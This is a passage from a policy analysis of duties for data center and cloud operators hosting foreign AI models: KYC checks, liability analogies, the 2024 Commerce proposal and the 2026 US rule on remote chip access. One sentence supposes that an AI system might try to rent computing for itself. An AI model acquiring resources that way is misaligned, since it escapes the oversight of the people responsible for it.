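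Some evidence favors the rules. *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026), from the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal*, reports that the tax authority's criminal investigators used bank filings in most of their financial crime cases. Cato's figures seem to count against the rules, since only 11.7% of the tax authority's investigations began with a suspicious activity report. Both findings can be true if investigators mostly search bank filings after they have a suspect. This is a reason to have data center operators keep records that investigators can request, rather than send a constant stream of alerts.

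Operators would have some advantages over banks. Far fewer companies can host frontier training, and they have far fewer customers training models at that scale. But banks know which crimes to look for, while most countries have not defined what a foreign developer may not train. Operators would also share the banks' conflict of interest. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) notes that handling launderers' money is often profitable and that major banks have repeatedly failed to meet their obligations.

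American law has taken nearly the opposite approach to companies that carry or store other people's material online. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the internet civil liberties group CDT, gives the usual justification that the threat of liability makes these companies less willing to host what users post. An operator liable for any harm a model caused might likewise drop every model it did not know well, including harmless ones from small foreign developers.

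The US Supreme Court strengthened this protection in March 2026. Sony and other music companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that a provider is liable only if it encouraged its customers' infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. The majority added that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's conduct, it ordinarily says so expressly. The case concerned only copyright, but it suggests that American operators will not have broad duties unless a legislature enacts them.

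An internet provider is more like a cloud company that rents bare machines than a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's machines compute every answer. Under a separate copyright rule, a company can be liable if it profits directly from an infringement and could have supervised the person responsible. An appeals court had cleared Cox under that rule because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A managed service that charges by use and can filter prompts would have a weaker defense if legislators adopted a similar rule for AI.

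Some scholars doubt that even ordinary websites should be shielded from liability. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics does not justify a broad shield, because platforms can profit from bad actors and can monitor them automatically. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making cloud providers and other commercial distributors of open-weight models liable for foreseeable harms when safeguards are defective or missing. It draws on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity but covers models distributed as part of a commercial offering. A company selling access to DeepSeek's R1 could then be easier to sue than DeepSeek, which released the model's weights for free.

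Airlines are a third model. Heim and colleagues mention that airlines must keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to board certain people. Many countries also fine airlines that bring in passengers without the required visas, which is close to what a host state would ask of an operator. A government can punish an airline more easily than a foreign passenger because the airline has staff and aircraft at the airport. The check is easy because a government has already decided whom to admit, and airline staff need only read a document. Most foreign models have no equivalent of a visa, so a government would have to start approving models before it could require operators to check for approval.

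Port officials have dealt with foreign safety standards for decades. Panama is mainly responsible for overseeing the condition of ships registered there, even those that only sail between Rotterdam and Singapore. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, officials in the ports a ship visits can check its certificates, and they normally accept valid ones. But if they have clear grounds to think the ship's condition does not match its certificates, they can inspect it and stop it from sailing until the owner fixes the problem.

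These inspections work without the cooperation of the ship's home country, and a host state needs a system that can do the same when an AI developer is out of reach. But the inspections depend on detailed standards that most seafaring countries have accepted, and no standards for frontier models are as settled. Public inspectors also decide which ships are safe, rather than the company that runs the dock. In a similar system for AI, a regulator would examine the foreign model, and the operator would give the regulator access and carry out its orders.

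### Objections and replies

Most operators cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, which is a good reason not to make a cloud provider liable for everything a tenant's model does. It is a weaker reason to reject duties that require little judgment, such as confirming a customer's identity or obeying an order to disconnect that customer. The provider of a managed model service has less of an excuse, because it chooses which models to sell and can test its own copies before selling access to them.

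Operators that fear liability may also refuse too many customers. In Huang's analysis, people who protect their property in ways that can hurt innocent visitors, such as keeping a guard dog, take too many precautions because they do not bear all of the harm. A cloud company has much the same incentive if it risks a large fine for accepting one bad customer but loses only some rent by turning away a good one. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns AI agents acting on users' behalf, would hold platforms responsible for arbitrarily excluding approved agents and for refusing one without giving logged reasons. An AI hosting law could include the same safeguards.

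Monitoring can harm innocent customers. Companies process trade secrets and medical records on rented machines, and a duty to inspect those machines would expose both. Heim and colleagues reply that an operator can estimate a job's size and general type from billing, power and network records, without reading its content. They add that frontier customers are mostly large companies, and that privacy law restricts information about companies less than information about individuals. Their reply is more convincing for training models than for serving them, where the most useful evidence of misuse is what individual users wrote.

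Governments may misuse the access too. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services when asked. A foreign developer could reasonably worry that a host state would use a safety rule to obtain the developer's model weights. Confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a job even from the machine's owner, might let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing anything else. As of 2024, though, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

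If operators share the blame, developers may take less care, for example by testing a model less thoroughly because they expect the host to catch misuse or pay part of the damages. Similarly, in Huang's analysis, people spend less on protecting themselves when the state enforces the law more strongly. The danger is greatest with closed models, because the developer knows far more about the model than the host does.

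Legislators can reduce this risk by keeping the developer's penalties unchanged and giving the host different tasks. *Delegation Rights* proposes assigning responsibility for a risk to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control it. That is usually the developer for a model's dangerous abilities and the host for a customer using a false identity. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that governments should not treat developers' duties as complete substitutes for duties further down the chain. Once an open-weight model has been released, its developer can do little about existing copies, so duties on hosts cannot weaken the developer's control over those copies, but they could still make the developer less careful before release.

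Strict duties in one country may send business to another. Heim and colleagues accept this and think an oversight system needs wide international adoption to last. They expect some governments may advertise light regulation to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. As one remedy, they consider having the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar rules, but this would work only while the sellers kept their lead in chipmaking.

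The risk of relocation also varies by duty. An identity check is little trouble for an honest customer, so it is a poor reason to move a large project abroad. Companies that serve local users often want machines nearby for speed, which makes serving a model harder to relocate than training one. The American rule on remote access to chips is the closest thing to a test of how readily customers move.

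The largest cloud companies have financial interests in the developers they would police. Google trains its own models, and Heim and colleagues describe close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. Both partners gain from rapid progress, so they have reason to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower programs and rules that keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers. If a developer runs its own data center, they say, regulators may have to inspect it directly.

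A cloud company might also treat a competitor too harshly and cite safety as the reason. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of laws that require companies to police other companies, warns that such laws create broad, unaccountable authority when they are badly designed. Foreign developers could be especially vulnerable, because refusing to host them might be popular in the host state. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. If Amazon refused to host DeepSeek's models on safety grounds while selling Anthropic's Claude, a regulator should be able to find out what standard Amazon used and whether Claude had to meet it too.

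## Checking who the customer is

An operator can't refuse the right customers, or help anyone trace them later, unless it knows who they are. Banks call checking this know-your-customer, or KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes KYC as a requirement to verify clients' identities before giving them access to particular goods or services. In practice, people use the term for four different checks. A law that required "KYC" without specifying which checks could mean anything from collecting an email address to monitoring a customer's chip use for months.

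### Four levels of checking

The operator's most basic check is to confirm that the person or company opening an account exists and is who they claim to be, for instance by comparing a company's name and address with a government register.

An ownership check identifies the people behind a company. The American definition of a beneficial owner, which Egan and Heim borrow from financial rules, is an individual who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. This suits a bank looking for a criminal behind a front company, but it is less useful for AI. If the customer is a subsidiary of a large company with thousands of shareholders, there may be no individual who owns 25%, and the operator could end up with the names of a few executives when it needs the parent company's. An AI rule should require the names of both the beneficial owners and the parent company. An identity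 check on Spring, Nscale's tenant in Singapore, would have confirmed that it was a registered company, but asking about its parent should have put ByteDance's name on file.

To check intended use, the operator asks what the customer plans to do, such as train a new model or run a finished one. The operator then monitors whether the first three answers stay true. The customer may gain new owners, rent far more chips than it first ordered, or use them in a way that doesn't fit its stated purpose.

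Identity and ownership checks rely mainly on documents, so even a colocation provider that never logs in to its tenant's machines can do them. The other two checks depend on what the operator can see.

| | Identity | Ownership | Intended use | Continuing monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation provider | Yes | Yes | Can ask, but can compare the answer only with the power and space ordered | New owners, power draw |
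| Cloud provider | Yes | Yes | Can compare the answer with the chips and network ordered | New owners, chip-hours, network traffic |
| Managed model service | Yes | Yes | Can compare the answer with the model chosen | New owners, use of each model, and prompts where its terms allow review |
| Developer at its own site | Its own users | Its own users | Its own users | Full, but nobody independent checks the developer |

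### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for American companies that rent out AI chips. It starts with a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's rented chips perform. Cloud companies can calculate this total from the hours and chip types on their bills. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly. Their later comment to the US Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), supported the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order, which was more than had been used to train any model at the time.

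An operator can't always know in advance how much computing a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore propose warning the customer as its use passes levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold before completing the checks, the operator would cut off its access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold and a few use far more. Orders of this size are worth tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so the operator would normally know about them before the work starts.

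The checks above the threshold cover all four levels. The operator would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, and lists of directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also record dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers. It would check what it received against government registers. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the computing for and, where relevant, give details of anyone it was subletting to. After that, the operator would watch for broad changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it would only run a finished model.

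The operator would keep records of the customers it had supplied and those it had refused. It would report any customer that matched the government's definition of "high-risk" to the government. Possible signs include a name on a sanctions list, funding from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. Some other suggested signs are much broader, such as having a director or senior manager affiliated with a research institution in a "country of concern." Many harmless start-ups would also fit that description, so a report on those grounds should lead to questions rather than an automatic refusal.

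Separate rules would determine which customers a cloud company must refuse. Egan and Heim wanted to stop companies on the US Entity List, a list of organizations subject to special export restrictions, from renting above the threshold without a license. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't recall an exported chip, and because they feared a ban would send customers to clouds outside American control. The US government has since gone further than they advised, with a November 2026 rule that Haslam (2026) describes in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* as closing the cloud rental workaround.

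### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The rule was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names and to ensure the government knew when foreigners used American clouds to train powerful models.

For the first purpose, every American cloud provider would have needed a written customer identification program. Providers would have had to collect each prospective customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using methods they chose themselves, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The program would have had to state when the provider would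 refuse, restrict or close an account after a failed check. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

These identity checks had no computing threshold, so they applied to free trials as well as huge clusters. They also applied to services that have little to do with AI, such as proxy servers. The proposal covered products on which customers can run software of their choice, so the checks probably did not apply to a pure managed model service, where customers only send prompts to a model, as they can on Bedrock.

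The proposal set rules for resellers because the company that owns the machines may not know who is renting them through a reseller. American resellers would have had the same duties as any other provider. American providers would have had to ensure that foreign resellers of their services ran identification programs of the same standard. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. However, the proposal did not treat an American cloud company's foreign subsidiaries as American providers, which left out many data centers abroad.

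For the second purpose, a provider would have had to file a report within 15 days whenever it knew that its dealings with a foreign person could result in the training of a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate owner and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later rules.

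One of the proposal's examples shows who must report when a site has several layers of operators. An American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a building someone else owns. The company has to report the training, but the building's owner does not.

The department estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on about 25 cloud providers. The high figure adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, though the department conceded that most of them probably do not resell cloud services.

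The cost estimate also assumes that each provider would open only 100 to 1,000 covered accounts a year, which seems far too few for the four companies that dominate the market. At the department's estimates of 20 minutes and $39 per account, a provider with 100,000 new foreign customers a year would spend $3.9 million checking them. Software could lower that cost considerably.

Industry comments were mostly about cost and scope. *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports a concern that honest AI developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the checks. Some commenters wanted the department to drop the disclosure requirements, and others wanted it to narrow them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supports the aim of keeping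 foreign hackers off American clouds but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow, but more than a year later the department had not issued one. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order behind the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. The basic identity checks kept their legal basis because they rested on a different order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

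### What operators check now

When the Commerce Department asked cloud companies in 2021 what they collected before opening an account, commenters replied that the data varied but that providers normally required an email address and a payment method. Neither verifies the customer's identity. Large customers probably face closer scrutiny, since Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies may already run checks similar to know-your-customer (KYC) checks on big orders to make sure they get paid. A credit check of this kind shows only whether the customer has money, so a well-funded front company could pass it.

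The strongest pressure on newer firms comes from their main supplier. Many neoclouds, companies whose business is buying AI chips and renting them out, depend on Nvidia. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

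Two other reports from November 2026 describe Nvidia's limits on Chinese business. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that foreign cloud providers must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Seyfferth (2026), relaying a CNBC story in *Nvidia-Chips nur ohne chinesische Mieter*, reports that neoclouds get chips only if they rent nothing to Chinese companies. The two accounts may concern different groups of customers, or Nvidia may have tightened its policy during the month.

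If the reports are right, Nvidia is running a private KYC scheme that neoclouds must take seriously because they could lose their chip supply. The scheme also suggests that handing over a customer list is practical for a small company. But it is a poor substitute for a safety law. A list that named Spring would not by itself reveal ByteDance, and a fraudster with a local company would pass a check only for Chinese customers. A neocloud that lost its supply would have no published standard to appeal to. Nvidia would also learn a lot about its customers' businesses.

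### A shell company and a reseller

Suppose a foreign developer wants to train a frontier model without attracting attention. It sets up a company called Larch in a third country, with a registered address, a bank account and two local directors. Larch rents 10,000 chips for four months from a foreign reseller, which leases them from an American cloud provider. Companies use subsidiaries like this for many lawful reasons, so Larch's existence doesn't prove that the developer is hiding anything.

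With no checks beyond billing, the cloud provider knows the reseller's name and sees 10,000 busy chips. It may never have heard of Larch.

An identity check by the reseller confirms that Larch is a registered company and that the payments come from its own account. This information is accurate, but the reseller learns almost nothing about the developer from it. The check still has some value because an investigator who later asks who rented the machines will get a name, an address and a bank. The cloud provider has this information only if the reseller must keep it and pass it on when asked.

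An ownership check could expose the arrangement. If one founder owns most of the developer, the founder's name should appear. If the developer's shares are widely held, the reseller needs to ask about parent companies. Either way, the check depends partly on Larch's honesty and partly on the quality of company registers. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their owners would help. The US Treasury has since narrowed the requirement and plans to make the narrower version final, according to *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise.

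Next, the reseller asks what the chips are for, and Larch says they will run a customer service chatbot. The reseller can't read Larch's code, but it can see that Larch has asked for all 10,000 chips on one fast network. Training a large model needs that kind of network, while a chatbot can usually run on many smaller groups of machines. Egan and Heim recommend checking details like this because customers normally specify them when they order.

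Monitoring would show when the cluster is approaching 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster performs 10^19 and reaches 10^26 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, just inside the four-month lease. Egan and Heim's warnings would come on days 58 and 93. The reseller could also have done this calculation before signing the lease and completed its checks before Larch started work.

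Under the 2024 proposal, the reseller would have had 15 days to report the training run to the cloud provider, and the provider would have had to pass the report to the government within 30 days of the transaction. Officials could then have compared Larch's name with tax, customs and intelligence records that no private company has. None of the four checks would have shown whether the model was dangerous, but the government would have known whom to ask.

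Determined customers can defeat these checks by lying or by dividing their business among several companies. Egan and Heim suggest that operators compare their lists of large customers using private set intersection, a technique that shows two companies which names are on both lists without revealing the rest. Competitors who share customer information may break antitrust law, so operators would first need official guidance or a legal exemption. Few companies rent computing on this scale, so government staff could also investigate some of them directly.

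### Customers who only run a finished model

A threshold based on training makes sense for a customer like Larch but works badly for one who downloads a finished model and runs it, as is usual with open-weight models. Egan and Heim left this use of computing out of their scheme.

The developer of a foreign open-weight model has already done the compute-intensive training. A customer running the model on 100 of the chips in the example would need almost 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the count would miss that customer even if it sent an enormous number of fraudulent messages during that time. But the count would flag an ordinary company serving a popular chatbot on 10,000 chips, because the company would pass the same total in 116 days without training anything.

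For rented machines, a better test is how much computing power a customer controls at one time. The operator knows this from the contract on the first day and doesn't need to know whether the customer is training or serving models. Faisal reports that the November 2026 export rule uses a similar test, based on the capacity a data center supplies to companies with headquarters in China. A capacity test would also cover weather forecasters and drug companies, but checking their identity, ownership and purpose should be quick.

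A managed model service has better information because it knows which model each customer uses. It could verify the identity of everyone who wants to use one of its most capable models, even light users, because someone seeking help with a weapon might need only a few answers. It could check ownership only for companies that buy in very large volumes or ask it to remove a safety filter. The 2024 proposal would probably have missed these customers, although the operator is in the best position to check them.

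No size threshold will catch someone who runs a small copy of an open-weight model on a few rented machines, and a low one would cover huge numbers of harmless customers. For such small users, a host state can reasonably ask for no more than a verified name and a billing record that investigators can request later. Heim and Egan also propose that cloud companies report every six months how much computing they have contracted to each region of the world. These totals would not identify a small user, but a sudden rise could show that many small customers were adding up to something larger.

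### Domestic customers, privacy and small providers

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to verify only foreign customers, because the executive orders behind it dealt with foreign threats. But a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone to some extent, so providers would also have had to determine whether each customer and all its beneficial owners were American, and to use reasonable diligence with anyone who claimed to be. This would have caused domestic customers some of the same inconvenience. It also would have let a criminal with an American passport through without further checks.

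Nationality is a weak test for a law about the safety of hosted models, because a local customer can run a foreign open-weight model as easily as a foreign customer can, and cause the same harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered both local and foreign customers. Operators also have reason to check every customer because, as Egan and Heim note, an AI system might one day try to rent computing for itself. Operators should therefore confirm that a legitimate legal entity is behind each large account. Foreign customers may still need closer ownership checks, because foreign company registers can be harder to search and the owners harder to reach.

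The main argument against including domestic customers is privacy, and its strength depends on how many people the law covers. Egan and Heim's scheme would require intrusive details, including home addresses, but only from the owners and senior staff of a few companies spending tens of millions of dollars. The 2024 proposal would have collected less about each person but covered far more people. It would have recorded the IP address, date and time whenever a foreign customer accessed or administered an account. Over two years, such a log can show where someone lives, works and travels. A foreign journalist who rents a small proxy server to avoid government surveillance would have good reason to fear these records.

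The proposal limited the harm to privacy in some ways. It required providers to protect the records and restrict which employees could see them, and the department dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers because it considered this too burdensome. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies, still listed harm to privacy among its objections. Checking domestic customers down to the smallest account would multiply that harm for little gain in safety. With a high capacity threshold, the checks would mainly affect companies, which usually give much of the same information to their banks.

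A high threshold would also help small providers. The department's high cost estimate works out to about $93,000 a year per firm, which is trivial for Amazon but serious for a web host with ten employees. The department rejected an exemption for small firms because it expected attackers to use them. Instead, it let resellers adopt the identification program of the provider they buy from. Providers could also apply for an exemption if they ran an approved program against abuse, but that program would also cost money.

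The department's reason for refusing an exemption is sound for hackers, who need only one cheap server. It is much weaker for frontier training, because a cloud company with 30 employees and 10,000 AI chips can help someone train a frontier model, while a web host with no AI chips can't. For large training runs, an exemption should depend on how much AI computing a company can supply rather than on its number of employees or revenue.

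## The American rule on remote access to chips

The 2024 proposal on cloud customers never took effect, but since November 19, 2026, a different American rule has required many data centers abroad to identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries in the arms-embargo group, known as Country Group D:5, including Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Haiti, but most of the business at stake is Chinese.

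Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips even though sellers needed a license to send the same chips to those companies. That license requirement dates from November 2023 and applies to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position but keeps part of it.

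### Who needs a license, and when

A company needs a license to export a covered chip, or to transfer it from one foreign owner or country to another, if it knows that the chip is going to a data center of this kind. As in the 2024 proposal, knowing includes being aware of a high probability.

After the sale, the data center operator may need the license. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to serve a local bank, then wants to rent them to Tencent after the bank leaves. It needs an American license first, even if the original sale was proper. According to another law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including a company that had no part in the original export. It also covers chips bought inside a foreign-made server. American export rules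 often exempt foreign products that contain a small share of American parts, but this rule doesn't.

Operators already supplying this much computing to Chinese customers when BIS published the rule must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions," so their main risk seems to be losing their supply of new American chips.

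BIS also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to vet their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This check would have helped with Spring, Nscale's tenant in Norway, whose reported parent, ByteDance, is headquartered in Beijing.

However, whether a license is needed depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese investor with a small stake in a Singaporean company would not by itself trigger the requirement. A developer that moved its headquarters out of China might also escape it, although an operator would have to look closely at whether the move was genuine.

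The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption may be hard for an operator to apply, because the same chips can run a recommender system or a chatbot, and a cloud provider often has to rely on what the customer says to know which one is running.

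### How many chips reach the threshold

The rule applies when the computing supplied to these customers exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. American export regulations calculate a chip's TPP from its peak speed and the size of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers usually count both in the speeds they publish, so in practice TPP is the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. The calculation uses the speed without "sparsity," a shortcut that skips zeros and can double the advertised figure. If a chip can work with numbers of several sizes, its TPP is the highest result.

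Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for two newer Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
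| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000, depending on the version | 200 to 223 |

The 2,304 B200s that Nscale's lender financed at Glomfjord have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Only 334 B200s are needed to reach the threshold, and with the equipment around them they draw less than 0.7 megawatts. A data center too small for either the British bill or Singapore's new licenses could therefore need an American license because of a single customer.

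The threshold is also far below what frontier training needs. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in California's SB 53. A customer just over the threshold is more likely to be running a finished model or training a modest one. This fits the rule's stated purpose, which covers both running and training advanced models. Because the threshold measures capacity, it also avoids the weakness of the 10^26 test for customers who only run a model.

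Chips divided among several buildings can still exceed the threshold, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Cloud companies often connect their sites this way for ordinary reasons, so a company that rents Chinese customers a few dozen chips in each of many cities could exceed the threshold even if none of those customers is large. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

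The test for linked sites might not catch a Chinese company that rented 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated operators. The company would have 3,000 chips, about nine times the threshold, but each operator would be below it. Training one large model on chips divided this way would be awkward, but serving a finished model would be fairly easy, because each group of machines can handle its own users' requests. The operators would have to compare customer lists to notice the combined total.

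The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications for rental licenses case by case. On paper, this could make it easier for a Chinese company to rent the newest chips abroad than to import them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also introduced case-by-case review for sending certain chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal. But the change covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. It excludes Nvidia's B200, which is well above the TPP limit. How much this difference matters will depend on how many rental licenses BIS grants.

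### National security and model safety

The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on American technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The rule itself mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, which also worry AI safety researchers.

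But the rule restricts who gets the computing power. It does not require anyone to test a model, protect its weights or watch for misuse. A Norwegian developer could train a dangerous model on 50,000 chips in Norway without any safety testing, and the operator would not need a license to serve it. The operator would need a license if a Chinese hospital group rented 800 H100s in the same building to read X-rays.

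An operator that complies with the rule may therefore know a lot about who owns its customers without knowing anything about their models. The ownership information could still be useful to a safety regulator. A safety law could adopt the rule's capacity threshold, its question about the customer's ultimate parent, and its duty to check again when the customer changes. It could also require large customers of every nationality to show how they had tested their models.

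The new rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which included security conditions for data centers. The government never enforced the earlier rule.

### The three cases under the rule

For closed models, who receives the computing matters more than where the model was developed. Amazon doesn't need a license under the rule to serve Claude from a data center in Europe to European customers. It could need one to serve a Chinese customer, because the rule covers both direct and indirect access to computing, and a managed model service arguably provides indirect access. But the operator would have to estimate how many chips that customer's requests occupied, because customers of such a service generally share its chips and pay for the text they send and receive.

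If the closed model comes from a Chinese developer, the contract affects whether the computing is "for" that developer. A developer that rents machines in Frankfurt to serve its own model is plainly a Chinese customer. The answer is less clear if a German operator licenses the weights and sells access to German companies on its own account.

The rule largely does not cover the hosting of foreign open-weight models. Amazon can keep selling access to DeepSeek's R1 to customers outside the listed countries, on any number of chips, because DeepSeek receives no computing. The rule would cover a Chinese retailer that ran an American open-weight model on 1,000 H100s in Norway. It does not address what a Chinese open-weight model might do in the hands of a local fraudster.

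The rule was written for the rented-compute case. Nscale would need a license by February 17 to keep supplying Spring at Glomfjord, unless the chips run recommender systems. That exception could matter a great deal because Spring's reported parent owns TikTok, which depends on a recommender system. Nscale might not need a license while Spring used the chips to recommend videos, but would need one if Spring switched to training a chatbot. Nscale would have trouble noticing the change unless its contract required Spring to report it.

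The 100,000 chips that Tencent plans to rent through Oracle would total more than 130 times the threshold, even if each is only as fast as an H100. The 90-day period is only for operators that were already supplying this much computing to Chinese customers, so any other operator would need a license before starting. Oracle's American headquarters would not exempt it. The rule would not appear to cover any of the chips located in the United States, however, because it applies to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries.

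### Nvidia's conditions for its customers

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the rule came out. In July 2026 it more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and introduced tougher vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026).

The condition that cloud companies do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers followed in early November. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, relays a Financial Times report based on five people familiar with the matter. Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed on the condition verbally, and it applies only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Stan describes the limit as a share of the services a company sells, and Udinmwen as a share of revenue. A cloud company could meet one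 version but not the other, and because the condition isn't in writing, the company would have to ask its Nvidia salesperson which one applied.

Nvidia's condition and the government's rule restrict different operators. A cloud company with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition, but it would be far over the American threshold. A small company that rented all of its 300 B200s to Chinese customers would be under the threshold but would not meet Nvidia's condition, so it could lose its supply of chips without breaking any law.

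Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer limits over a ban, since Chinese tenants help its customers pay for chips. Asked about the 51% condition, the company argued that American AI infrastructure must succeed worldwide for the United States to win the AI race. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was unaware of the report but hoped for fair and non-discriminatory treatment of companies from every country.

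### Operators in Southeast Asia

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS believes that chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to be diverted to places where they aren't allowed. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

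Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, even if both serve the same local customers. The US government can add countries to the list. It also says it may impose import restrictions or further chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to do their own checks on operators.

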